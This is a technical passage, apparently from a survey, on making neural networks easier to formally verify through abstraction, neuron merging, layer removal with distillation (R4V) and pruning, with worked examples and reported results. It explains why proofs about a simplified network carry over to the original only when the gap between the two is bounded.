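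Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a very small example. The input x lies in [20, 21], and two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(10x) and h₂ = ReLU(x). The output is 3h₁ + 4h₂, which equals 34x in this region. Both neurons are increasing. The merged neuron has incoming weight max(10, 1) = 10 and outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7, so the abstract network computes 70x. What the verifier can conclude depends on the limit:

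| Limit on the output | Abstract network | Original network | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | At most 1,470 | At most 714 | The proof carries over |
| 800 | 1,400 at x = 20 | 680 at x = 20 | Spurious counterexample, and the property is true |
| 700 | 1,400 at x = 20 | 680 at x = 20, but 714 at x = 21 | Spurious counterexample, and the property is false |

A spurious counterexample is therefore no evidence that the original network is safe. With a limit of 700, the verifier happened to return an input that the original network handles correctly, but the original breaks the limit on another input in the region.

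The merging rule also requires non-negative inputs, because a larger weight gives a larger value only if the number it multiplies is not negative. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, but the network's own inputs may be. The absolute-value network from the first section adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Merging them gives 2 ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −1, while the original outputs 1. The abstract output is too low there, so a proof about it would not cover the original. Rewriting the network in terms of x + 1, which is never negative on [−1, 2], fixes this. If the merged neuron also takes the larger bias, the abstract network computes 2x + 4, which is a valid upper bound but reaches 8, while the true maximum is 2.

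### Refining after a spurious counterexample

When a counterexample is spurious, the method undoes some of the merging and tries again. In the example above, a single split restores the original network. With larger groups, the method has to choose which neuron to split off.

Suppose three neurons compute x₁ − 2x₂, 4x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂ before their ReLUs, and the method has merged them into one that computes 4x₁ − x₂. At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. Elboher and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying the error in an incoming weight by the error in the neuron's value. The first neuron scores 3 × 3 = 9, the second 0 and the third 2 × 2 = 4, so the method splits off the first and leaves the other two merged.

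Each split brings the abstract network closer to the original. Since there are only finitely many merges to undo, the loop must end, at worst with a network equivalent to the original. The procedure is therefore sound and complete if the verifier it uses is.

Elboher and colleagues tested this on the 45 aircraft networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. They ran the verifier Marabou with and without merging, and allowed 20 hours per question. The median times below cover only the questions that both versions solved.

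| Questions | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on collision avoidance | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

With merging, most of the robustness questions were solved almost instantly, but 88 more went unsolved than without it. For the collision-avoidance questions, the final abstract networks had an average of 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals (counting inputs and outputs). The abstract networks were still faster to verify, probably because many of the original neurons remained merged.

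### Getting fewer spurious counterexamples

Merging loses a lot of precision when the two neurons have very different weights, like the 10 and 1 above. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds a second way to remove a neuron. Its tool, NARv, can freeze an increasing neuron at its upper bound or a decreasing one at its lower bound. The neuron's contribution to the next layer is then constant, so NARv adds it to that layer's biases.

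In the example, h₂ lies between 20 and 21. Freezing it at 21 gives an output of 30x + 84, which is at most 714, so the verifier can prove the limit of 800 without refinement. But this abstract network is valid only for the region that produced the bound, while the merged network 70x is valid for every non-negative input.

NARv also needs at most two copies of each neuron instead of four. A comparison with the earlier merging method used 900 robustness questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of one hour each. At the largest perturbation tested, NARv solved 886, while the earlier method solved 327 or 233, depending on how it chose its first abstract network. NARv's final networks had 229 hidden neurons on average, compared with 884 and 684 for those two versions of the earlier method.

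On a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with 600 hidden neurons, Marabou solved 34 of 48 questions with NARv, up from 16 without it. On the easiest questions about a handwritten-digit network, using NARv with Marabou took 100 seconds, compared with 60 for Marabou alone.

If NARv undoes its simplification steps in the wrong order, the resulting network may no longer bound the original. For example, if it merged two neurons in one layer and then two in the layer before, it must undo the second merge first. NARv therefore records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

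Cohen and colleagues keep the abstract network unchanged and raise the limit. If A(x) exceeds N(x) by at least d everywhere in the region, then proving A(x) ≤ c + d is enough to prove N(x) ≤ c. In their example, the smallest abstract output is 1,400 and the largest original output is 714, so d = 686 and the limit rises from 800 to 1,486. The proof succeeds because the abstract output never exceeds 1,470.

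That calculation uses the largest output of the original, which would settle the question by itself. The idea is more useful when a tool can bound the difference directly. Here the difference is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720, so the limit could rise to 1,520.

### Cutting convolutional connections

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines an abstraction as sound if proving the property for the abstract model implies that the original network has it too. The abstract model therefore does not have to give a higher output than the original on every input. It may also contain variables that the original lacks. Cnn-Abs, a tool described in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022), uses such variables to remove convolutions.

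Cnn-Abs picks the deepest convolutional or max-pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in that layer, then cuts the neurons' incoming connections. Each neuron becomes an input that may take any value between its bounds. Earlier neurons no longer affect the output, so Cnn-Abs deletes them and gives the verifier only what remains, with the later layers' original weights.

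For every image in the region, the actual values of the cut neurons lie within their bounds, so the abstract network's possible outputs include all of the original's. If none of them violates the property, the original cannot violate it either. This works for any condition on the outputs, so Cnn-Abs doesn't have to classify neurons as increasing or decreasing.

The abstract network does not keep the relationship between the values of the cut neurons. In the earlier 3-by-3 example, where the centre pixel changed by α between −1 and 1, two outputs of the convolution were y₂ = −α and y₃ = α. Suppose the rest of the network computes ReLU(y₂) + ReLU(y₃).

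| Version | Largest output |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 |
| y₂ and y₃ both free in [−1, 1] | 2 |
| y₂ reconnected, y₃ still free | 2 |
| y₂ and y₃ both reconnected | 1 |
| Convolution deleted, with zeros for y₂ and y₃ | 0 |

With a limit of 2.5, the first abstract network gives a valid proof, but with a limit of 1.5, the verifier returns y₂ = y₃ = 1, which no image can produce. Cnn-Abs then reconnects neurons, starting with those it scores as most important. Reconnecting y₂ alone doesn't help, because y₃ can still be 1 when y₂ is 1.

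If a user simply deletes the layer, as in the last row, a verifier could prove that the simplified network's output stays below 0.5 even though the original's output reaches 1. Retraining afterwards does not provide a bound that holds for the original.

### What Cnn-Abs achieved

Ostrovsky and colleagues trained three small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, with test accuracies of 93.7%, 96.2% and 86.6%. For 100 images and three sizes of pixel change, they asked whether the label with the second-highest score could overtake the first. This is easier to prove than full robustness, which requires ruling out all nine other labels. They compared Cnn-Abs with Marabou alone, the verifier that Cnn-Abs uses internally, with a one-hour limit on each question.

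The table gives the number of questions solved out of 100, first by Marabou and then by Cnn-Abs.

| Network | Neurons | Change up to 0.01 | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,719 | 100, 100 | 87, 94 | 71, 87 |
| B | 4,564 | 96, 97 | 51, 67 | 9, 22 |
| C | 4,636 | 76, 79 | 15, 22 | 1, 5 |

Cnn-Abs solved 573 of the 900 questions and Marabou solved 506. On the questions both solved, Cnn-Abs took 15.7% less time on average. The abstraction may not account for all of the improvement, because Cnn-Abs also includes a new and tighter way to bound max pooling.

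In network A, the first cut removes 820 of the 860 ReLUs. It leaves 36 free inputs, a layer of 40 ReLUs and the ten outputs. Even so small a network was often enough for a proof, as the stage at which Cnn-Abs reached its answers shows:

| Stage | Proofs | Real counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| While computing bounds, before any cut | 147 | 0 |
| With every neuron in the layer cut | 349 | 9 |
| After reconnecting some neurons | 17 | 5 |
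| On the full original network | 13 | 33 |

Gradual refinement solved only 22 questions. In a separate trial on 100 images, reconnecting neurons in random order solved 73 questions, and the best of five planned orders solved 77. Most real counterexamples appeared only after Cnn-Abs had restored the whole network. One likely reason is that when every neuron in the layer is free, the image no longer affects the abstract output. The verifier can then return any image in the region, and nothing makes that image likely to fool the original network.

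This method is useful when a verifier rejects convolutions, because the verifier receives only the part of the network after the cut. A separate program computes the bounds and has to handle the convolutions. In DAVE-2, a cut after the fifth convolutional layer would leave 1,600 free inputs and the 1,325 neurons of the fully connected layers. But the first program would have to bound those 1,600 values through five convolutional layers, and loose bounds would make the abstract network useless. Ostrovsky and colleagues did not test anything near that size, and their tool reads only networks stored as a simple chain of layers in the Keras format.

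The evaluations of Cnn-Abs, NARv and the original merging method used only Marabou and Planet as baseline verifiers. They therefore do not show whether abstraction would also speed up a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which already computes good bounds quickly.

### Replacing neurons with an error interval

The merging method and NARv were both tested only on fully connected ReLU networks. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) presents a reduction that also works for sigmoid, tanh and any other activation that acts on one value at a time. The method finds neurons whose values stay close together over the input region, which often happens for neighbouring pixels in a convolutional network. It removes them and adds an interval to the next layer's bias to cover everything they could have contributed.

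For example, suppose three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed a later neuron with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The reduced network replaces all three with an unknown amount in that interval. The reduction is specific to the property, so a new input region usually needs a new reduced network.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) similarly removes as many neurons as possible while keeping the interval error in the next layer within a chosen tolerance.

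The proof carries over to the original network because of the interval. Other reduction methods merge neurons that behaved alike on a set of sample inputs. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that such methods rely on later inputs resembling the samples, whereas an abstraction computed from the weights can give guarantees for any input. Requiring formal error bounds from a sample-based method limits how much it can shrink the network. Ladner and Althoff report that 80 to 90% of the neurons remain in that case.

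As with exact rewriting, a bug in the program that builds the abstract network can make a proof worthless for the original. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof that an independent program could check. One part shows that the abstract network has the property, and the other shows that the abstract network covers the original. They worked out the rules for Ladner and Althoff's reduction with Marabou as the verifier, but had not yet implemented or tested the scheme.

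### Residual networks

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) uses "residual reasoning" to mean reusing earlier proof work after a refinement. The term does not refer to residual blocks, although the title could suggest that these methods already cover them. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation occurs when a merged increasing neuron is active. After splitting that neuron in two, it can skip the cases where both new neurons are active, provided that it has made matching splits elsewhere.

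This reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 on 1,080 questions about the aircraft networks. It requires changes inside the verifier, and the extra bookkeeping took almost a tenth of the running time. None of these networks has a skip connection.

No published work, including the 2025 work, seems to extend neuron merging or Cnn-Abs to residual networks. The two-part proof scheme does use skip connections, but to encode error intervals. It can do this by adding an extra input that feeds a later neuron directly, because Marabou can represent skip connections as linear constraints. The networks the scheme simplifies are still chains of layers.

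The transfer argument does not depend on the layout, so the idea behind Cnn-Abs would remain sound for a residual block, but the place of the cut would matter. If a tool cuts only the output of f, it cannot delete the earlier layers that compute x, because the skip connection still carries x to the addition. It also loses track of how f(x) depends on x, as interval propagation does. Cutting after the addition avoids both problems, if the tool that computes the bounds can handle the block precisely.

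A user could also use REDNet to turn a residual network into a chain that is exactly equivalent for one input region, then shrink that chain with an existing merging method. Because merging gives an upper bound, a proof about the final network would still cover the original residual network in that region.

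## Removing layers and skip connections, then retraining

Exact rewriting and abstraction limit how far a user can simplify a network, because every step has to preserve a proven relation to the original. R4V ("refactoring for verification"), which Shriver and colleagues built in 2019, does not have this requirement. It removes the parts of a network that a verifier cannot handle, then trains the remaining network to imitate the original. The resulting stand-in may behave much like the original on test data, but it has no proven relation to it.

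### Drop, scale and linearize

R4V numbers a network's layers and applies operations to the ones the user chooses. In the table, L is a set of layers, l is a layer before the change, l′ is the same layer afterwards, #l is the size of l, and ⊥ means the layer no longer exists.

| Operation | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| drop(L) | l′ = ⊥ for every l in L | Deletes the layers |
| scale(L, k) | #l′ = ⌊k · #l⌋ for every remaining l in L | Multiplies each layer's size by k, rounded down |
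| linearize(L) | If l = block(Add, {I, f}), then l′ = f | Removes the skip connection I |

A user cannot drop the output layer, because the new network must give the same number of outputs as the original. R4V also prevents users from dropping layers that only rearrange values, such as Transpose and Flatten, since the next layer needs its input in the right shape.

When R4V drops a layer, it resizes the layers that follow. If DAVE-2 loses its first fully connected layer, the next layer receives 1,600 values from the last convolution instead of the dropped layer's 1,164. Its old weight matrix no longer fits, so it needs new weights.

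Scaling changes the number of neurons in a fully connected layer, the number of kernels in a convolutional layer, or the height and width of the input image. Scaling the input also changes the property, because the two networks no longer take the same images.

Linearizing a residual block removes its skip connection but keeps the ReLUs in f, so the result is generally not a linear function. Before retraining, and for the same range of x, the same ReLUs are unstable with or without the skip connection, so removing it does not reduce the number of possible splits in the block.

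Rewriting x + f(x) exactly as a chain of layers requires extra neurons to pass x through the ReLUs unchanged. Linearize adds no neurons, so the retrained block has to approximate x + f(x) with the neurons that used to compute f alone.

The formula covers skip connections that carry x unchanged, but Shriver and colleagues also apply the operation to skip connections that resize x. The instructions for the public code, *R4V*, list dropping layers, scaling layers and scaling the input, but not linearize.

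### Training the student

The changed network starts untrained. R4V trains it by distillation, with the original as the teacher and the new network as the student. Both networks process the same images, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. For a network that outputs a steering angle, the quantity to reduce is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (s(xᵢ) − t(xᵢ))²,

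where s(xᵢ) and t(xᵢ) are the student's and the teacher's outputs for image xᵢ. If the teacher outputs 0.10 and 0.30 for two images and the student outputs 0.20 and 0.10, the MSE is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025.

For a classifier, the student learns from the teacher's scores for all labels, not just from the winning label. The scores also show, for example, which wrong label the teacher scores highest. The user can add the correct labels as a second target.

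The user can set a time limit for training, or an error threshold at which it stops. The paper's example configuration uses a threshold of 0.01. In the case studies, Shriver and colleagues instead ran a fixed number of passes through the training data, 50 for DAVE-2 and 100 for DroNet, and kept the version with the lowest error relative to the teacher on a separate set of validation images. This took about 11 hours per network. The error threshold and the choice of version both depend on average error over a finite set of images, so neither limits the error on any single input.

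### DAVE-2 without its convolutions

NVIDIA's trained DAVE-2 network is not public, so Shriver and colleagues used a version that other researchers had trained on driving data from Udacity. That version's mean squared error against the recorded steering angles was 0.008.

Dropping the five convolutional layers allowed Reluplex to process the network, but it removed 81,344 of the network's 82,669 neurons. Reluplex's ten proofs for the retrained network took an average of 52 seconds each.

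The simplified network has 98% fewer neurons than the original DAVE-2 but takes about 17 times as much storage, because its first fully connected layer has far more weights. In the original, that layer receives 1,600 values from the last convolution. Without the convolutions, it receives all 30,000 values of the image, so it needs 30,000 × 1,164 weights, or about 35 million. The whole original network has 2.1 million parameters.

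The student's MSE relative to the original was 0.062, well above the limit of 0.01 that Shriver and colleagues set later in the paper. They report the same error for two much smaller students, with 161 and 11 neurons, although errors from networks of such different sizes would not normally match to three decimal places.

One possible explanation is that training failed in all three cases and each student outputs nearly the same angle for every image. That would also make the proofs easy, since a nearly constant output meets every property whose recorded angle is within 10 degrees of it. This is only a guess, because the paper does not report the students' individual outputs.

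### DroNet without its skip connections

DroNet steers a drone by taking a 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image and outputting a steering angle and a probability of collision. The network has a convolutional layer and a max-pooling layer, then three residual blocks and a fully connected layer. Shriver and colleagues wrote ten properties for each output. The steering properties allow a deviation of 10 degrees, and the collision properties require the classification to stay the same. As with DAVE-2, each pixel value can change by up to 2.

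"Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification" describes an attempt to verify DroNet with ERAN's DeepPoly method, which the paper says could not handle residual blocks. R4V removed the first convolution with its max pooling, the last two residual blocks, and the skip connection in the remaining block. On the retrained network, ERAN reported eight properties as true and 12 as false, taking almost nine minutes for each.

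Some of the 12 properties reported as "false" may only be unproved. Shriver and colleagues modified ERAN to return DeepPoly's bounds on the steering angle, then checked whether those bounds lay within the permitted limits. The bounds can be loose, so a property may still be true when they fall only partly within the limits, and the correct verdict is then "unknown". The paper lists no unknown results for this network and mentions no counterexamples that would confirm the "false" verdicts.

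This student's error figures are also ambiguous, because the description of the method refers both to error relative to the teacher and to error relative to the target angle. The figures could measure agreement with either. The student's relative MSE on the steering angle was 0.020 and its relative accuracy on collisions was 0.979. The original scored 0.021 and 0.983 against the recorded data.

This is the only case study that uses linearize, and it also applies three drops. It therefore doesn't show how much removing a skip connection alone reduces accuracy or verification time.

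### Making a supported network easier to verify

R4V can also help when a verifier accepts a network but cannot reach a verdict. For example, Neurify returned "unknown" for ten properties of the original DAVE-2. Neurify sometimes crashed, so each result is the best of up to five attempts.

R4V dropped three convolutional and two fully connected layers, leaving the same layout as a version Neurify's developers had simplified by hand. Neurify proved all ten properties of the retrained network in an average of 2,449 seconds each, about an eighth of what it had spent on the original.

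The Planet verifier accepts residual blocks, so R4V kept one of DroNet's blocks complete with its skip connection. It removed the other two blocks, along with the first convolution and the max pooling, and shrank the input from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10. Planet proved one property, refuted two and ran out of resources on 17.

The paper's text and table are inconsistent about this result. The table covers 20 properties, which matches the description of the experiment, but the text refers to three out of ten. The text also gives the time to refute a property as a little over 16.5 hours, but the average in the table is 45,423 seconds, or 12.6 hours.

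### Searching for a suitable version of DAVE-2

Removing more layers usually makes verification faster but can make the student less accurate. Shriver and colleagues looked for versions of DAVE-2 with a relative MSE below 0.01 on which Neurify could decide every property in under three hours. They call the MSE limit arbitrary. They recommend starting with large changes, such as dropping about half of the network, and then removing more or less depending on which looks better.

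The table shows the main steps of the search, plus the network they gave to Reluplex. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Parameters | Relative MSE | Verdicts on ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 2.1 million | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.2 million | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| Four fully connected | 81,345 | 0.1 million | 0.008 | Neurify could not run |
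| Last two convolutional | 77,933 | 4.7 million | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| Last four convolutional | 56,621 | 64.5 million | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| All five convolutional | 1,325 | 35.0 million | 0.062 | 10 proved, by Reluplex |
| All but one small fully connected layer | 11 | 0.3 million | 0.062 | 10 proved |

Dropping two fully connected layers removed only 1.5% of the neurons, yet it gave the lowest error of any student in the table and turned all ten unknown results into proofs. It kept every convolution, so it would not help a user whose verifier does not support convolutional layers.

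Simplifying a network can also create a compatibility problem. Dropping all four fully connected layers produced a valid network that Neurify could not process, because the program requires a fully connected layer after the convolutions.

Verification time fell fairly steadily as more layers were removed. Neurify was 2.1 times as fast with one layer removed, 3.6 times with two, 6.3 times with three and 9.4 times with four, even though the last two networks have many more weights than the original. The figure for three layers does not match the paper's introduction, which gives an average of 5,000 seconds for the same network. That would be only about four times as fast as the original.

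The verdicts did not follow that pattern. Neurify left four of the ten properties undecided after R4V removed two convolutions, but decided all ten after R4V removed four. The architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, because R4V trained each student network separately and different training runs produce different weights.

Three of the 16 students met both limits. One of them kept only the first convolution, and Shriver and colleagues call its error of 0.008 acceptable. They name it 0____56789A, with an underscore for each dropped layer. The underscores are missing from some copies of the paper, so this network is easy to confuse with the one that has no convolutions and an error of 0.062.

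Shriver and colleagues proposed that developers deploy a student that passes both tests. Shriver's later work on DNNV took a different approach. According to Shriver's 2022 thesis, the results of its rewritings map back to the original problem.

### Generating benchmarks with R4V

R4V has also been used where the student does not have to match the original. Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, presented GDVB, a program that uses R4V to turn one network into a set of test problems for verifiers. The verifiers are tested on the students themselves, so a verdict only has to be correct for the student it is about.

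GDVB varies seven features of a problem: the number of neurons, the numbers of fully connected and convolutional layers, the number of input values and their range, and the size and position of the region in the property. Most features have five possible levels, such as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original. Trying every combination for DAVE-2 would take 112,500 problems.

GDVB instead chooses problems so that every allowed pair of levels appears at least once. For example, with three features at two levels each, four problems cover every pair, while covering every combination takes eight. For DAVE-2, GDVB needed 44 problems.

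The DAVE-2 benchmark restricts versions without convolutions. Xu and colleagues explain that removing the convolutions makes the first fully connected layer so large that training is difficult. This fits the poor results of the earlier student networks without convolutions.

Each network was trained five times, and nine verifiers were run with a limit of four hours per problem. Even the two best, Neurify and ERAN with DeepPoly, solved fewer than half of the DAVE-2 problems. BaB, an older branch-and-bound tool, solved none of them. Training took 158 hours of computing time, and verification took 772 hours.

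In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one architecture ten times from different starting weights, and the number of properties that Planet could decide varied between the copies. The DAVE-2 search compared architectures using one trained network each, so those comparisons may partly reflect chance.

Developers of later verifiers used GDVB to make problems hard enough to show differences between the best tools. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, used GDVB to create 60 problems. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) started with 608 combinations of network and property, ran two leading verifiers on each for up to 200 seconds, and arrived at 90 hard problems.

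Recent work has moved away from retraining as a way to create verification benchmarks. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) argues that retraining and distillation take substantial resources and often produce problems with unknown correct answers. It presents ReluSplitter, a tool that starts from existing benchmarks instead. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs problems whose correct answers are known in advance. These problems exposed an implementation bug in a popular verifier and raised several concerns about numerical tolerances.

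### Pruning before verification

Pruning removes individual weights or neurons instead of whole layers. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether it makes fully connected networks easier to verify. They compared two methods:

- Weight pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and then retrains the network.
- Neuron pruning adds a penalty during training that pushes the scale factors in batch normalisation towards zero. It then deletes the neurons with the smallest factors and retrains the rest.

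The next table gives results for a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and each tool had ten minutes per question. The last three columns count the questions each tool settled, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for the others. The robustness score comes from a simple attack, and a higher score is better.

| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Robustness score | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
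|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 0.346 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 25% of neurons removed | 83 | 40,482 | 98.2% | 0.264 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 0.204 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 0.170 | 18 | 16 | 20 |

Removing neurons helped more than removing weights, even though the network with 27 neurons has almost twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one. Removing a neuron removes a possible split, whereas setting a weight to zero only saves some arithmetic. Weight pruning helped more when Guidotti and colleagues ran ERAN in a mode that only computes bounds. The weight-pruned network took 0.23 seconds per question, the neuron-pruned one 0.40 and the original 2.12.

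Neuron pruning also made the digit classifier less robust. The version that was easiest to verify had about half the original's robustness score, although its accuracy fell by only three percentage points. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether pruning has preserved the property the user wants to verify. On a harder dataset of clothing images, every version had a robustness score below 0.08, and the effect of pruning was less clear.

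Pruning also caused numerical problems. On some heavily pruned networks, MIPVerify returned NaN (not a number) values, and its developers confirmed that the sparse matrices caused this. Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed. An attack had already found counterexamples for some of the queries, and for those this answer would have been a false proof. Guidotti and colleagues counted all such results as timeouts.

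### Using the original to check the result

A simplified network can help analyze the original if the user checks each result on the original. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, use a pruned copy only to search for counterexamples. As with abstract networks, their program runs the original on each counterexample to discard the spurious ones. If none remain, the original may still have counterexamples, because the copy's outputs are not guaranteed to bound the original's.

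They tested this on 160 questions about small image classifiers, with a limit of five minutes each. The table shows the percentage of questions for which searching the copy found a real counterexample faster than searching the original directly. The figures exclude retraining time.

| Pruning method | 30% removed | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no retraining | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
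| Weights, then retraining | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Neurons, no retraining | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons, then retraining | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Some of the copies that weren't retrained classified images barely better than random guessing, but their counterexamples often worked on the original. Retraining after neuron pruning made the search less successful at every pruning level. Pham and colleagues suggest that retraining moves the copy further from the original, so the two share fewer counterexamples.

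This is a reason for caution about R4V, which also removes neurons and retrains. The comparison is not exact, because R4V trains the student on the teacher's outputs, while Pham and colleagues used ordinary retraining. When retraining time was included, searching the original network directly was usually faster.

Proofs need a stronger check than counterexamples do, because the user has to know how far apart the two networks' outputs can be on any input in the region. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) reports such a check for a distilled network, a student with five layers of 128 neurons trained to copy a larger network that predicts how a physical system moves. The researchers used a formal procedure to check that the student's output stays within 0.6 of the teacher's.

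With such a guarantee, a proof that a single output of the student never exceeds 4.4 would show that the same output of the teacher never exceeds 5. The check took 89 hours and used CROWN to bound the networks, so a user whose tools cannot handle the teacher's layers would still need another program that can.

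## What a proof about the retrained network says about the original

A proof about a student network trained by R4V applies to the original only if the user also proves a bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ throughout the input region. A low error on test images does not provide such a bound.

### Why the proof does not carry over by itself

Suppose a residual block has f(x) = 0.1x, for x between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 0.5. Without its skip connection, the block computes 0.1x, which is at most 0.1, so a verifier easily proves that the limit holds. The original block computes x + 0.1x = 1.1x, which exceeds the limit for every x above about 0.45 and reaches 1.1 at x = 1.

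Retraining could repair this block, because f could learn to compute 1.1x. But training compares the two networks only on the inputs in the dataset. Suppose the original network computes

T(x) = 20 ReLU(x − 0.55) − 40 ReLU(x − 0.6) + 20 ReLU(x − 0.65).

The original network's output is zero except for a narrow peak between x = 0.55 and x = 0.65, which reaches 1 at x = 0.6. If the test inputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a student that always outputs zero has a mean squared error (MSE) of zero. A verifier can prove that the student's output never exceeds 0.5, even though the original's does.

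Simplification can also make a property easier to prove by removing the behaviour that the property is about. A network that ignores its input passes every check that only requires the output to stay the same. A nearly constant output may explain why Neurify proved all ten properties of the 11-neuron DAVE-2 student. Shriver and colleagues rejected that student because of its error, although it would have looked like one of the best if judged only by the number of proofs.

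As with abstract networks, counterexamples are easier to use because the user can check each one by running the original on it once. If the student takes smaller images, the user must first turn the counterexample into a full-size image. Planet refuted two properties of a DroNet student that takes images of 10 by 10 pixels, while the original takes 200 by 200. Each pixel in the small image corresponds to 400 in the large one, so many large images shrink to the same small image. If the shrinking step averages pixels, the user can add each small-image pixel's change to all 400 pixels it represents, which keeps every change within the permitted 2. Shriver and colleagues do not report running the original on these counterexamples.

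### What a low average error shows

The R4V paper accepts a DAVE-2 student if its MSE relative to the original is below 0.01. It does not state the unit of the steering angle, but radians fit best. The paper calls an MSE of 0.062 too large, and in degrees that would mean a typical gap of only a quarter of a degree.

If the unit is radians, the square root of the MSE is the root-mean-square gap in radians, an average that gives large errors more weight. The table compares it with the 10-degree tolerance in the steering properties.

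| Layers removed from DAVE-2 | Relative MSE | Root-mean-square gap | Share of images that could be off by 10° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five convolutional | 0.062 | 14.3° | No useful limit |
| Last four convolutional | 0.008 | 5.1° | At most 26% |
| Two fully connected | 0.003 | 3.1° | At most 10% |

The last column uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has average A, it is at least c in at most A/c of cases. Here the quantity is the squared gap, and its average is the MSE. For a gap of ten degrees, or 0.1745 radians, c is 0.1745 squared, or 0.0305. An MSE of 0.008 therefore gives a bound of 0.008/0.0305, or 26%. For an MSE of 0.062 the bound is 204%, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 100%.

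These limits describe the worst case. With an MSE of 0.008, the gap between the student and the original can reach 10 degrees on 26% of the images only if it is exactly 10 degrees on those images and zero on the rest. If the gaps followed a normal distribution centred on zero, only about 5% would reach 10 degrees. Steering errors could be less evenly spread, with a few large ones on sharp bends. Rounding also matters slightly, since a reported MSE of 0.003 could be almost 0.0035, which would raise the last limit from 10% to 11%.

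Shriver and colleagues do not say clearly whether the figures cover the validation images or the 15,837 test images. If they cover the test images, 26% would be about 4,160 images, far more than the ten used in the properties, so the student could be off by 10 degrees or more on all ten.

The original network's MSE against the recorded angles is 0.008, so by the same calculation, it could miss the recorded angle by 10 degrees or more on up to 26% of images. Since the properties are centred on recorded angles, the original may fail some of them even on unchanged images. Running it on the ten unchanged images would show whether it does, but the paper does not report those outputs.

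The larger problem is that each property covers a region of slightly changed images. The average error normally includes only the unchanged image from that region, so it does not limit the gap between the two networks on the other images.

Adding randomly perturbed images to the test set would not solve this problem, because the sample could miss the single bad image that makes the property false. Two networks can also classify most ordinary images the same way but respond differently to small changes, as the pruned digit classifiers of Guidotti and colleagues did.

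### The margin rule

A limit on the largest gap does what an average cannot. Let T be the original network, S the stand-in and δ a number such that

|T(x) − S(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the input region.

To show that T(x) stays between a and b, it is enough to prove that S(x) stays between a + δ and b − δ. The proof for the upper limit is one line:

T(x) ≤ S(x) + δ ≤ (b − δ) + δ = b.

The lower limit works the same way. If a DAVE-2 student's output never differed from the original's by more than 3 degrees in the region, a proof that the student stays within 7 degrees of the recorded angle would show that the original stays within 10. If the two could differ by more than 10 degrees, no proof about the student could establish that the original stays within 10 degrees of the recorded angle.

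In the residual block above, the two versions differ by x, so δ = 1. To show that the original never exceeds 1.2, the user has to prove that the version without the skip connection never exceeds 0.2. This is true, since that version never exceeds 0.1. For a limit of 0.5, that version would have to stay at or below −0.5. It does not, so the user cannot use the rule to reach the false conclusion that the original never exceeds 0.5.

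Classifiers need a larger margin because two scores can move towards each other. Suppose each of the original's scores differs from the student's by at most δ, and the student scores label k higher than label j by more than 2δ. Then

T_k − T_j ≥ (S_k − δ) − (S_j + δ) = (S_k − S_j) − 2δ > 0,

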